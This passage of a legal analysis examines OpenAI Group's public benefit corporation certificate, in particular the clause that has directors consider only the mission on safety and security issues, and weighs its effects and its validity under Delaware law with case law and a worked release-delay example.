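If the lender were an ordinary corporation, and the offers were equally certain to go through, its board would have to take the $12. Because the lender is a PBC, its board could take either. The directors could defend the $12 offer by saying that it gave stockholders 20% more and that most students would still get loans, or the $10 offer by saying that the price was fair and that the company exists to help students who cannot borrow elsewhere. Both decisions would be informed and disinterested, and a person of sound judgment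 could approve either.

A stockholder who thought the board had chosen wrongly would need to find a fault in the process or a conflict of interest to challenge the choice in court, because a judge applying the safe harbour does not decide which offer struck the better balance. The statute also does not require the board to be consistent, so the directors could favour students this year and stockholders the next.

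### Whether balancing constrains anyone

Critics can make a good case from these provisions that the duty has no real force. The directors choose the weights, and the people the company is meant to benefit cannot sue. Only large stockholders can sue, and they will seldom go to court to complain that the directors gave too much weight to profit. Even if one did and won, a director without a conflict would probably pay no damages.

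Defenders of the form reply that it is mainly meant to free directors who already want to act on the company's purpose. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, made this argument about company sales in a 2014 article that Cook quotes. When a PBC's board is selling control, it can prefer the buyer who would treat workers, customers or the environment best even if another buyer will pay more, which a conventional board cannot do. The same freedom might have helped the craigslist directors in eBay v. Newmark, though they would still have had to show that they were disinterested.

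Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters more depends on who chooses the directors. In most companies, the stockholders choose them and can replace a board that gives up too much of their money. At the Group, the Foundation appoints the directors, so it can choose people who will use their freedom for the mission. That freedom should help the mission more there than in a PBC whose investors control the board, although the Foundation also owns 26% of the Group and so has a financial reason to want the stock to rise.

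It is still unclear how far this freedom extends in a sale of control. Frederick Alexander and colleagues suggested in 2014, in another article that Cook cites, that courts might continue to ask whether directors had acted reasonably to get the most total value from a sale, while deferring to them on how to divide that value between stockholders and the public. Under this approach, the student lender's board could still take the $10 offer for the students' sake, but it would have to make a reasonable effort to find out whether the same buyer would have paid $11. Cook's ruling leaves room for this approach. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026), however, emphasizes the ruling's deference to directors, and concludes that a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose should have "significant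 protection and flexibility".

The duty probably has most effect on how boards prepare their decisions. A board that has read nothing about the public benefit risks losing the safe harbour. A court could in principle still block its decision, because section 365(c) deals with directors' liability and legal costs and does not rule out an injunction. The law firm Akerman advises PBC boards to record in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests. MPower's stockholders argued that the lack of any such record showed that the board had done no balancing. Cook rejected the argument because they had raised it only in a brief, not in their complaint, and had offered no supporting facts. He added that they could have asked to inspect the company's records, which a better-prepared plaintiff would do.

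The requirement to consider every interest also limits a board that wants to put its mission first. Its directors may accept a large loss to stockholders for the public's benefit, but they have to know roughly how large the loss is and take it into account. If they refused to consider it at all, they would not be balancing, however good their reasons.

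## What the safety and security clause requires, and how it departs from balancing

On safety and security issues, the Group's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission. They must disregard every other interest, including any loss to stockholders, however large. The balancing duty forbids directors from excluding interests in this way.

### The wording

The clause is in the second paragraph of Article III. The wording discussed here comes from the certificate, as quoted by Fried and Reiter, who omit two passages. The California Attorney General described the clause in paragraph 8 of his memorandum, and Not For Private Gain reproduces the matching description from paragraph 6 of the Delaware statement.

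| | Certificate, Article III | California memorandum | Delaware statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | "the Board of Directors" | "the PBC Board" | "the PBC directors" |
| Opening condition | "having considered the appropriate balance of the factors" in the paragraph before | None | None |
| Duty | "must solely consider the Mission" | "consider only the Mission" | Same as California |
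| What directors may not consider | "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" | Same | Same |
| Subject | "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" | Same, with express mention of the Safety and Security Committee's decisions | Same as California |
| Protection for those who comply | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Using "solely" rather than "only" makes no difference. The certificate puts the duty on the board, which acts by vote, while the Delaware statement refers to directors. This also makes little difference, because the certificate's next sentence deals with each board member's fiduciary duties.

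Both attorneys general describe the clause as covering everything the Foundation's committee does and decides in that role. The certificate probably has similar wording, because Fried and Reiter's quotation from it breaks off where those words would come. The Delaware Department of Justice extended the subject to the OpenAI enterprise "and its technology" in its press release, but a press release cannot broaden what the certificate covers.

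The clause's opening condition refers to factors in the preceding paragraph, presumably the three interests that the statute requires a PBC's board to balance. If the condition were an instruction for each decision, directors would have to weigh stockholders' financial interests and then decide without considering them. The condition makes more sense as a record that the company has already balanced these interests and given the mission all the weight on safety and security issues. This reading also links the clause to the statute, which strengthens the argument that the clause is valid. A stockholder could still cite the condition to argue that directors must balance the interests before they do anything else.

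The certificate also defines the mission at greater length than the attorneys general do. The goal is still for AGI to benefit all of humanity, but the certificate adds "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". The word "safely" appears in Article III only in the next sentence, outside the definition, which says the Group "may" support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely.

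The rest of the paragraph protects the people who apply the clause. Directors who comply with it have met their fiduciary duties, and neither directors nor officers are liable for "complying or facilitating compliance". The board has the duty to consider only the mission, but officers need protection too because they write the test reports and carry out a decision to hold back a model. These protections do not cover a director who ignores the clause, but the paragraph does not set a penalty for her either.

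### Reading the operative words

The requirement to "solely consider the Mission" limits the reasons directors may act on, without dictating the result. They may approve a release that earns billions of dollars if they approve it because it serves the mission. Directors of an ordinary PBC may choose to put their public benefit first, but the Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

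"The pecuniary interests of stockholders" covers dividends, the share price and the company's valuation in its next funding round or a stock market listing. It also covers the Foundation's finances, because the Foundation is a stockholder. Besides its 26% stake, the Foundation has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the value of the Group's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. When the clause applies, the Group's directors are not allowed to consider the Foundation's gain, even though the Foundation would spend the money on charity.

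The words "or any other interest" remove the separate weight that the statute gives to people materially affected by the company's conduct. If OpenAI withdraws a model for safety reasons, a small firm whose product depends on that model can no longer expect the board to consider its loss except as a very small part of the effect on humanity. The same goes for employees who would lose bonuses and business customers who had planned around a release date.

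The phrase also covers the company's survival. Fried and Reiter recount that during the nonprofit board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. On safety and security issues, the clause supports that director's position, since the company's survival is no longer a reason in itself.

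Because of the exclusion, a director needs a longer argument to consider harm to users under the clause than a safety provision should require. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that endangers a few thousand vulnerable people. Under the balancing duty, the board must consider them because they are materially affected. Under the clause, a director has to explain how their injuries bear on whether AGI benefits all of humanity. She can argue that they are part of humanity, and that a company that tolerates such injuries now is unlikely to manage AGI well.

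A court might avoid the problem by reading "any other interest" to mean interests that compete with the mission. That would fit what the attorneys general were trying to achieve. In paragraph 12 of the memorandum, OpenAI separately promises the California Attorney General that it will keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

### Excluding an interest and ranking it second

Under the operating agreement of OpenAI's old LLC, the duty to the mission ranked above any obligation to make a profit. Profit still counted, but the mission took precedence whenever the two conflicted.

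Suppose two outside laboratories can test a new model equally well and equally fast, but one charges $5 million and the other $40 million. The mission gives the directors no reason to prefer either. Directors who rank the mission above the investors' interests would then consider those interests and choose the cheaper laboratory, while directors who exclude the investors' interests would have no basis left for choosing.

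A completely strict exclusion would also leave directors with no reason to stop buying safety measures, because they could always run another test. Any sensible board would choose the cheaper laboratory because the extra $35 million could pay for other safety research. That is a good reason, but it depends on treating money as a means to the mission.

Under a ranking, directors still see the revenue forecast in the board papers, and a very large number may sway them even when they believe they are putting the mission first. Exclusion is meant to prevent this by barring them from using the number at all. But they cannot forget it, since they approve budgets and forecasts at other meetings. They are like jurors told to disregard something they have already heard. The California Attorney General did get OpenAI to agree to annual training for directors who sit on both boards, so that they understand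 that their duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests".

The Delaware Department of Justice said Attorney General Jennings aimed for the safety mission to have "primacy" and not be "diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC", which is closer to a ranking than to balancing.

The clause is stricter than the old rule but covers much less. The operating agreement put the mission first in every decision, whereas the clause excludes profit from consideration only on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain criticizes in particular the clause's failure to expressly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission. Investors who moved from the LLC to the Group lost any claim to have their interests considered in safety and security decisions, but those interests are now part of the balancing in all other decisions.

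OpenAI's public descriptions mostly reflect the balancing requirement. OpenAI says on its website that the Group must advance its mission and consider the interests of "all stakeholders", so that the mission and commercial success "advance together". In its May 2025 announcement of the plan, it described a PBC as a company that must consider its shareholders and its mission. These descriptions are accurate for decisions about pricing or hiring, but on a safety issue the Group's directors are not allowed to consider all stakeholders, and they must accept that the mission and commercial success might not advance together.

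### Revenue as a means to the mission

OpenAI originally took investors' money to further its mission. The nonprofit's directors realized that donations would not pay for their plans, and in 2019 they set up the for-profit company to take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. In *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain described this structure as a way to harness market forces without letting them overwhelm the charitable purpose.

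A director who wants to release a model without further testing could use the same idea and never mention the stockholders. The argument would be:

1. Whether AGI benefits humanity depends partly on which companies lead its development.
2. If OpenAI falls behind, a less careful company will take its place.
3. OpenAI needs revenue to keep up.
4. Delaying this release would cost enough revenue to make OpenAI fall behind.
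5. Falling behind would do more harm than the delay would prevent.

If all five premises are true, the mission itself favours the release. The text of the certificate gives the argument some support, because the clause excludes *interests*. Revenue is a fact that may affect the mission, while the stockholders' claim to the revenue is an interest. The definition of the mission also mentions funding AI research, which takes money. (It mentions research only as a way of ensuring that AGI benefits people, so more research is not automatically more mission.)

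The first premise is hard to deny, and the OpenAI Charter makes the same point when it says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have influence. The third premise is true in general, as the history of the 2019 investment suggests.

The second premise is much more doubtful. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers are catching up with OpenAI or may have passed it. If so, it matters less whether OpenAI stays in front, and the director would have to show that OpenAI is more careful than all the companies that would lead without it. But the same fact weakens the case for delay, because holding back OpenAI's model prevents less harm if competitors are about to release models that are just as dangerous.

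The fourth premise will usually be the weakest. A company may need billions of dollars a year to keep up without needing the revenue from one model over one two-month period, so the director has to show that this specific loss would put OpenAI behind. For the fifth premise, she then has to compare the harm from a rival's lead with the harm from an early release, and nobody can measure either with much confidence.

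Critics can object that this argument still lets directors consider profit under another name. Every dollar the stockholders lose is also a dollar the Group cannot spend on research, so a director can describe any commercial worry as a worry about the mission. If that were enough to satisfy the clause, it would change the reasons recorded in the minutes without changing the decisions.

The objection has force because directors will hear the argument from everyone with power over the company. Under what Fried and Reiter call the standard critique of mission-controlled companies, the people guarding the mission eventually give way to investors, business partners, founders and employees who own stock. A 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note they cite calls this "amoral drift" and suggests that it may be inevitable. Any of these groups can sincerely tell the board that the mission needs the money, without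 asking it to put profit first.

Reading the clause so strictly that directors could not consider revenue at all would not work in practice, because safety researchers need to be paid and a bankrupt company could not protect its models from theft. That reading fits Jennings's concern about the pecuniary interests of the company itself, and not just its stockholders, but a board that had to ignore whether it could afford its own safeguards would serve the mission badly.

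A better response is to accept that money can count as a means to the mission, but only within strict limits. Money that would go to dividends does not count. A higher share price counts only to the extent that it would help raise funds the mission needs, and revenue only to the extent that it would change OpenAI's research or safeguards.

Directors can test their reasoning by imagining that a donor offered to replace everything the delay would take from the research and safety budgets, while the stockholders still bore a fall in their share value. If the directors would still want to release the model at once, and had no other reason connected to the mission, they would be considering the stockholders.

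The argument also depends on the evidence for its premises. Not For Private Gain hopes that the attorneys general will require the Safety and Security Committee to document, when it makes an important decision, that it "solely and effectively considered the charitable mission". If the Group's board kept a similar record, it would have to write down why a particular loss of revenue would put OpenAI behind a particular competitor, which is much harder than saying that the mission needs money.

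The Foundation offers a second way to bring money back in. In May 2025, OpenAI said that the nonprofit's large shareholding would give it better resources to support many benefits, and the Foundation has since committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. A director might argue that an early release would raise the value of the Foundation's shares and so pay for medical research that benefits humanity. This argument is weaker than the one about rivals, because the Foundation's gain is a stockholder's pecuniary interest, which the clause excludes by name, and because the company's profits would fund the research whether or not AGI itself turned out well.

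### An eight-week delay under three rules

The difference between the rules is easier to see in an example. The one below is invented, as are all its figures.

The Group has finished a new model and wants to release it. Its testers discover that the model sometimes helps users attack hospital computer networks, and better safeguards would take eight weeks to build. The board has these estimates:

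- The delay would cost the Group $600 million in revenue, all of it profit.
- If the Group releases the model now, there is a 3% chance of a major attack that would cost the public $20 billion. The safeguards would lower the chance to 1%.
- A major attack would cost the Group itself $7.5 billion in lawsuits and lost business.
- Customers would lose $100 million worth of benefits by waiting eight weeks.

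The safeguards reduce the chance of an attack by two percentage points. On average, that saves the public $400 million (2% of $20 billion) and the Group $150 million (2% of $7.5 billion). Subtracting the Group's saving from the lost revenue leaves stockholders with a net cost of $450 million from the delay.

In an ordinary corporation, the estimates favour releasing the model now. The board could still delay if it honestly thought the estimates understated the damage an attack would do to the company's reputation, and the business judgment rule would probably protect it. But if the directors accepted the estimates and delayed purely for the public's sake, they would have the same problem as the craigslist directors in eBay v. Newmark.

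In a default PBC, the answer depends on how much weight the directors give each interest. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could weight the three interests equally, or give profit 20% and the other two 40% each. With equal weights, the stockholders' loss of $450 million, the customers' loss of $100 million and the public's gain of $400 million produce a weighted total of minus $50 million, so the board releases the model. With profit at 20%, the total is plus $30 million, so the board waits. Informed and disinterested directors could defend either decision.

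If the release is a safety and security issue, the clause bars the board from counting the stockholders' $450 million. The board still counts the customers' $100 million, because eight weeks without a useful model is a loss to people and so affects the mission. The delay is then worth $300 million to humanity, and the board should wait.

| Rule | What the board counts | Value of the delay | Decision |
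|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Stockholders' long-run value | −$450 million | Release, unless the board honestly believes that waiting pays in the long run |
| Default PBC | Stockholders, customers and the public | −$50 million with equal weights, +$30 million with profit at 20% | Either |
| Safety and security clause | The mission only | +$300 million | Wait |

A director who favoured release could still use the argument about rivals. To change the result, she would have to show that a $450 million loss to the Group would set the mission back by more than $300 million, or about 67 cents of harm to humanity for each dollar lost. That might be true if the Group were about to run out of cash, but it would be hard to believe of a company with tens of billions of dollars to spend.

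The clause does not always favour caution, because directors who consider only the mission must still consider what people lose by waiting. If the model would also help doctors treat patients, so that an eight-week delay cost people $500 million rather than $100 million, the mission would favour an immediate release despite the 3% risk.

The result also depends on estimates that the clause does not control. If the directors put the current risk of an attack at 1.5% instead of 3%, the safeguards would save the public only $100 million, the same amount customers lose by waiting. A board under commercial pressure could reach the decision it wanted by choosing an optimistic estimate, without mentioning revenue. Real estimates are much less certain than those in the example, so directors would have plenty of room to do this.

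### Investors and self-appointed guardians

Fried and Reiter worry that the Group's directors may give the mission too much weight and harm both the mission and the investors, whereas most critics worry that the directors will give it too little. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and whom investors cannot replace. The Foundation's directors fit the description because they choose their own successors. Their pay cannot be tied to so open-ended a mission, and nobody with money at stake can dismiss them, so little stops them from making an expensive mistake.

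The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to create a board controlled by independent directors who would protect Ben & Jerry's "social mission" and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about two decades.

In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the independent directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, which Fried and Reiter say was far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

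The directors also failed to get what they wanted. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, although its old licence would have expired unless the company agreed to renew it. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed the investors and also achieved the opposite of their mission as they understood it.

They see the same pattern in the attempt to fire Altman. The board gave in within a week, after 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the directors resigned.

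Fried and Reiter argue that the 2025 restructuring left this risk in place. Self-appointed directors still control the company, and the main legal change is that those on the Group's board now owe the duties of a PBC's directors. Fried and Reiter conclude that, on safety and security issues, those duties do nothing to stop directors from harming investors. They add that many AI projects raise safety questions and that "facilitating compliance" is a broad phrase, so directors will often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit.

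They contrast OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival AI developer founded by former OpenAI employees, where a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the guardians. The Group's other stockholders can remove some directors, but the Foundation can immediately appoint replacements.

Two companies are weak evidence for a general rule, and the cases differ in important ways. Unilever could defeat the Ben & Jerry's directors because it controlled the business. The Foundation appoints the Group's whole board, so no investor can override its decisions in the same way. The motives in both cases are also uncertain. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the OpenAI directors may simply have disliked Altman, in which case the episode is little evidence of what happens when directors follow the mission. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the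 disputes.

Their account of 2023 is more useful for showing the limits of legal duties. The directors had complete control on paper and no duty to make a profit. They lost because the staff could leave and rebuild the company somewhere else. The clause protects directors from liability to stockholders, but not from a walkout. If holding back a model would send most of the researchers to a less careful competitor, directors who consider only the mission have to take that into account. Employees who care about their shares can therefore still influence a safety decision.

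Fried and Reiter doubt that the Foundation's directors will repeat the events of 2023 soon. OpenAI presumably chose its current directors partly because it expected them to behave differently. The directors also know what happened to their predecessors, and they direct the Foundation's spending, which grows with the Group's profits. Fried and Reiter think the directors may well be tempted in the near term to let profit or growth override the mission. They also say they do not know whether having guardians whom investors cannot remove is good for society.

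OpenAI could answer the complaint on behalf of investors by saying that they bought with notice, since the clause is in a public certificate that anyone buying stock in the Group can read. Investors in the old LLC received an even plainer warning that they might lose all their money, that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", and that nobody could be sure what role money would play after AGI. Large investors could also bargain. According to Fried and Reiter, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the LLC with a corporation that had no cap on profits. An investor strong enough to demand that could have asked for better terms on safety decisions, or paid less for its shares.

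This is a good answer to the objection that the clause treats investors unfairly, but it is incomplete. Investors can know the clause's wording without knowing how the company will apply it, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers. The answer will also be weaker after a stock market listing, when people will own the shares through index funds without having chosen them.

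The answer also misses part of Fried and Reiter's argument. Their paper is largely a warning to prospective buyers of such shares, and the notice is one more reason to heed it. Investors can accept a risk to their own money, but their consent doesn't affect whether directors who ignore profit will serve the mission well.

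## Whether Delaware law allows such a clause, and how it could be changed

Investors who bought shares knowing about the clause could still challenge it if Delaware law does not allow it. Section 365(a) provides that a PBC's board "shall" balance three interests, but the clause limits the Group's board to one of them on safety and security issues. A certificate cannot override the statute that gives it force, so the clause is valid only if the balancing duty allows such an exception.

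No court is known to have ruled on the question. The California Attorney General's memorandum and the Delaware statement both describe the clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)" of the corporation law. Neither mentions section 365(a), the source of the difficulty. The phrase is evidence of what the parties believed, but it would not bind a Delaware judge.

### What a certificate may change

Under Section 141(a), the board manages a corporation's business unless the corporation law or the certificate provides otherwise. A certificate that uses this exception can assign the board's statutory powers and duties to other people and set the extent to which they are performed. Section 102(b)(1) is broader, allowing almost any provision that limits or regulates directors' powers unless it is "contrary to the laws of this State".

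The Delaware Supreme Court explained those words in Sterling v. Mayflower Hotel (1952). Hilton Hotels was merging a hotel company it controlled into itself, and minority stockholders sued. They complained, among other things, that the board had reached a quorum only by counting directors with ties to Hilton. Those directors would not have counted under the common law, but they did under the hotel company's certificate. The court upheld the provision, holding that a certificate may depart from the common law so long as it does not violate a statute or a settled public policy, including one implicit in the corporation law.

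Sterling supplies the test for OpenAI's clause but doesn't settle whether the clause is valid, because the clause departs from a statute. Jones Apparel v. Maxwell Shoe, a 2004 Court of Chancery decision, comes closer to settling it. Jones wanted Maxwell's stockholders to replace their board by written consent, and the dispute was over the record date, which determines who may take part. The statute provides that a board "may" fix that date, but Maxwell's certificate took that power away from its board. The board argued that the certificate could not do this because the statute did not expressly allow it. Leo Strine, then a vice chancellor, upheld the certificate. He held that a court should look at the policy behind a statutory rule and not insist on a phrase such as "unless the certificate provides otherwise".

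The case for OpenAI's clause follows from these decisions:

1. The balancing duty is one of the board's statutory duties, because the PBC subchapter is part of the same chapter of the Delaware Code as section 141(a). A certificate can therefore adjust the extent to which the board performs it.
2. A rule about the reasons on which directors may act regulates how they use their powers, which section 102(b)(1) allows.
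3. Section 365(a) does not expressly allow certificates to vary the duty, but after Jones Apparel it does not have to.
4. Delaware created the PBC so that companies could serve people besides their stockholders. The clause advances that policy.

The point about section 141(a) is clever but untested. Companies normally use the exception to move decisions from the board to someone else, whereas the clause leaves the decisions with the board and limits the reasons it may consider. Jones Apparel also helps less than it first appears to, because Maxwell's certificate removed a power its board never had to use, while OpenAI's suspends a duty. A court would probably need a stronger reason to let a company drop a duty than to let it give up an optional power, especially if the duty protects other people.

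The Delaware Supreme Court's 2020 decision in Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi also supports the clause's validity. The certificates of Blue Apron, Roku and Stitch Fix required stockholders to bring certain securities claims in federal court. The court upheld these provisions and read section 102(b)(1) broadly. It also held that anyone who challenges a provision on its face, before the company has applied it, must show that it could never operate lawfully.

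If a violation depends on what the board decides, it would be hard to show that the clause violates the statute every time it applies, because a board that also weighs stockholders' interests will often make the same choice about safety as one that considers only the mission. But if the violation is refusing to consider stockholders at all, the clause violates the statute every time. Salzberg doesn't resolve this, because it was about where stockholders can sue, not what directors owe them.

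### The balancing duty as mandatory law

The strongest argument against the clause is in the text of the PBC subchapter. Section 365(a) says "shall" when it requires balancing, and it makes no exception for what a company's certificate provides. Section 362, which defines a PBC, also says the company "shall be managed in a manner that balances" the three interests. On this view, balancing is part of what makes a company a PBC, and a company that gives it up on an important subject no longer complies with the form it chose.

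The subchapter mentions certificates where the legislature wanted them to make a difference. Section 365(c) lets a certificate limit the consequences of failing to balance, and section 366 lets it require more frequent or more public reports. Neither section lets a certificate change the interests that directors balance. Under section 361, the subchapter prevails where its requirements differ from the rest of the corporation law, which weakens the argument based on section 141(a).

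Critics could also draw some support from Vice Chancellor Cook's ruling that MPower's directors could not make price their only goal, arguing that directors cannot make the mission their only goal either. But MPower's certificate had no clause like OpenAI's, so Cook applied the default duty and did not consider whether a company could change it.

If a PBC's certificate may limit directors to a single interest in safety decisions, it is not obvious why it may not limit them to a different one in pricing decisions. A certificate might, for example, require directors to consider only stockholders' profit "in respect of pricing and product issues". The company could then use the PBC label while ignoring the public in most of its business, and a court would surely be suspicious. OpenAI's defenders could answer that the statute exists to promote public benefits and that OpenAI's clause serves that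 purpose. That is a reasonable distinction, although the statute also protects stockholders' financial interests.

### Whether the clause waives loyalty

Critics can also argue that a Delaware corporation may not entirely waive its directors' duty of loyalty. An LLC can eliminate fiduciary duties in its operating agreement, but the corporation law has only narrower permissions. These include section 102(b)(7), which allows protection from damages, and section 122(17), which lets a company give up business opportunities in advance so that its directors or investors can pursue them.

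New Enterprise Associates v. Rich, a 2023 decision by Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, addressed whether stockholders can agree not to sue. Investors in a software company had promised not to sue over a future sale if it met certain conditions. The company's backers later arranged a sale, and the investors sued anyway, alleging that insiders had first issued themselves cheap shares. Laster held that stockholders could make such a promise if it was specific and reasonable, but that it could not protect people who had intentionally harmed them.

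The decision shows that Delaware lets people tailor fiduciary duties, but the investors in that case were sophisticated and had signed the agreement themselves. OpenAI's clause binds everyone who later buys a share, including people who sign nothing. It also covers a whole category of decisions, whereas the investors' agreement concerned a sale on agreed terms. However, the clause does not stop stockholders from suing over a director's self-dealing.

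Totta v. CCSB Financial is less favorable to the clause. The certificate of a small Missouri bank's parent barred anyone from voting more than 10% of its shares and made the board's good-faith interpretation of that limit "conclusive and binding". The directors had some of their opponents' votes thrown out in a contested election and kept control. Laster ruled in 2022 that the provision did not prevent the court from reviewing the directors' loyalty in the usual way, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 2023.

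But the directors in Totta were protecting their own positions, which OpenAI's clause does not allow. The clause excludes "any other interest", which must include a director's own bonus, shares or reputation, so in this respect it is stricter than ordinary law. It does change whom the directors serve, but the PBC statute already does that. The loyalty objection therefore adds little to the objection that balancing is mandatory.

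The sentence that protects the people who apply the clause seems to go further than section 102(b)(7) allows. As Fried and Reiter quote it, the sentence rules out "any liability whatsoever", but that section does not let a certificate free anyone from damages for disloyalty or bad faith, or free officers from damages in suits brought on the company's behalf. OpenAI could answer that someone who does what a valid certificate requires has not breached a duty, so there is no breach to excuse. This argument works for a director who honestly applies the clause. It would not protect a director who used a safety issue as a pretext for helping a friend's company, but she would not be complying with the clause either. If a court thought the sentence went too far, it could refuse to enforce it and leave the directors' duty in place.

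### The clause as a way of balancing

A third reading, based on the clause's opening condition, avoids the conflict with the statute by treating the clause as a balance that OpenAI struck in advance. Under this reading, the mission gets full weight on safety and security issues, and directors still balance the three interests on all other issues.

Section 365(a) can be read to allow the clause, because it governs how the board manages the company's "business and affairs", and most of the Group's business has nothing to do with the clause. The board still considers stockholders' interests when it sets prices, raises money or buys another company. If it excludes those interests only from safety decisions, it could be said to manage the business as a whole in a balanced way. Companies often make similar rules. An airline might decide never to skip an inspection because of cost, for example,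 without being accused of ignoring its investors.

The weak point of the comparison is that the airline's board could change its rule at any time, whereas OpenAI's directors could not revise the balance set by the clause on their own, even if new facts made it look foolish. The statute makes the board responsible for balancing, but the clause has future boards follow a decision that others made. Section 365(b) also protects directors "with respect to a decision" that involves balancing, which suggests that they balance one decision at a time.

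The reading also depends on how much of the business the clause covers. If many AI projects involve safety and security issues, as Fried and Reiter expect, the three interests would seldom be weighed against each other, and it would be harder to argue that the Group as a whole was balancing them. A broad definition of "safety and security" would therefore help the mission in individual cases but make the clause more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

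Even so, the clause will probably survive, and its best defence is that it is a form of balancing. It covers one subject, appears in a public document and leaves stockholders' interests in place on other subjects. Delaware judges are reluctant to rewrite certificates, and they would know that the state's Attorney General had demanded this provision. But the textual argument against the clause is good enough that OpenAI could not safely assume it would win.

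If a court struck down the clause, the Group's directors would return to the balancing duty. They could still favour the mission, but they would have to consider what their caution cost the stockholders.

### What the Moelis case adds

Delaware's most important recent dispute about section 141(a) concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. When the bank went public in 2014, it signed an agreement giving its founder, Ken Moelis, the right to approve most major company decisions. A pension fund that owned shares sued nearly nine years later. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that the approval rights were void because they took too much power from the board. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), the court recognized that the same rights would have been valid in the company's certificate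 of incorporation.

That part of the ruling favours OpenAI, because the safety and security clause is in the certificate. It may also explain why the attorneys general referred to section 141(a), since the Moelis ruling was still on appeal when they finished their work. But the ruling concerned restrictions on a board's power in an ordinary corporation, not whether a certificate can change a PBC's balancing duty.

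The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision on 20 January 2026, in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor. As Governance Intelligence explains, the court held that the approval rights were at most "voidable", meaning a court could set them aside if someone challenged them in time. They were not void from the start, because Moelis could have obtained the same rights by lawful means. The claim arose in 2014, when the company disclosed the agreement, and the pension fund sued too late under laches, which bars claims after unreasonable delay. The court used Delaware's three-year limit for ordinary lawsuits as a guide. It did not decide whether the rights violated section 141(a).

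If a court applied the same approach to OpenAI's clause, stockholders would have until about 28 October 2028 to challenge it on its face. Someone who bought shares in a 2027 listing might have little more than a year. A stockholder who objected to a particular decision, rather than to the clause itself, could argue that the time limit ran from that decision.

The deadline might not apply to the strongest challenge, which is that no PBC certificate can set aside balancing. If that is right, the Group had no lawful way to adopt this rule. The rule would then look more like a void provision, which stockholders could challenge at any time. But according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Moelis' Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that every violation of a statute makes a provision void, so a late challenger could not count on the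 clause being void.

The first Moelis ruling also led Delaware's legislature to add section 122(18) in 2024, which lets a company give stockholders approval rights by contract. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that such a contract may include only terms that a certificate could lawfully contain. This matters to OpenAI because the Safety and Security Committee's approval right over the Group comes from a contract with the Foundation, which is a stockholder. A certificate could almost certainly give the Foundation a veto over model releases, so the committee's right should be more legally secure than the clause. The legislature can act quickly, as it did after the Moelis ruling, and it could settle the doubt about the clause by adding a sentence to section 365.

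### What commentators have said

Writers on OpenAI's clause have mostly assumed it is valid. Fried and Reiter discuss it at length and dislike what it could do to investors, but they treat it as binding. This is mild evidence that the clause is valid, since they had good reason to point out a legal defect.

Not For Private Gain's May 2025 letter, written before the clause existed, went further and treated balancing as a default that a certificate could modify. Its signatories included Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on public benefit corporations. The signatories had asked for the mission to come first in every decision, so they presumably think a narrower clause is lawful. But they were proposing a solution and did not discuss whether section 365(a) is one of the laws a certificate may not contradict.

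### Who would have to agree to a change

Under Delaware law, the board must normally approve a charter amendment and recommend it to the stockholders, and holders of a majority of the voting power must then vote for it. Microsoft and other investors therefore can't remove the clause on their own, however many shares they own.

The board might also have to apply the clause when deciding whether to remove it, since dropping a rule about how directors decide safety questions looks like a safety and security issue. If so, directors could propose the change only because they thought it served the mission, not because bankers had told them that a listing would raise more money without the clause.

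The Foundation would also have to agree in writing. Paragraph 7 of the California memorandum requires the Foundation's approval to "amend any provision of Article III", which contains the clause. This protection lasts as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. According to Fried and Reiter, the certificate requires it to keep only one share to control the election of directors. The Foundation's directors must act in furtherance of the mission when they decide whether to consent. But most of them also sit on the Group's board, so many of the same people would consider the amendment for both organizations.

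The Foundation could also give up its Class N stock, a decision that Paragraph 2 leaves to the Foundation's board. It would then lose its right to block changes to Article III. Giving up the stock would probably count as a change of control, which requires notice to California.

The Group might also be able to change the clause without the Foundation's approval through a merger. Companies can replace a certificate by merging with a subsidiary, and Delaware courts have sometimes held that a right to vote on amendments does not apply to a change made by merger unless its wording covers mergers. Paragraph 7 covers changes "by way of merger or otherwise" when they would harm the rights of Class N stock, but it does not use those words for Article III. The paragraph summarizes other documents, and the certificate itself may cover changes to Article III made by merger. The Foundation could also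 try to stop such a merger by replacing the Group's directors.

### Whether California would hear about it

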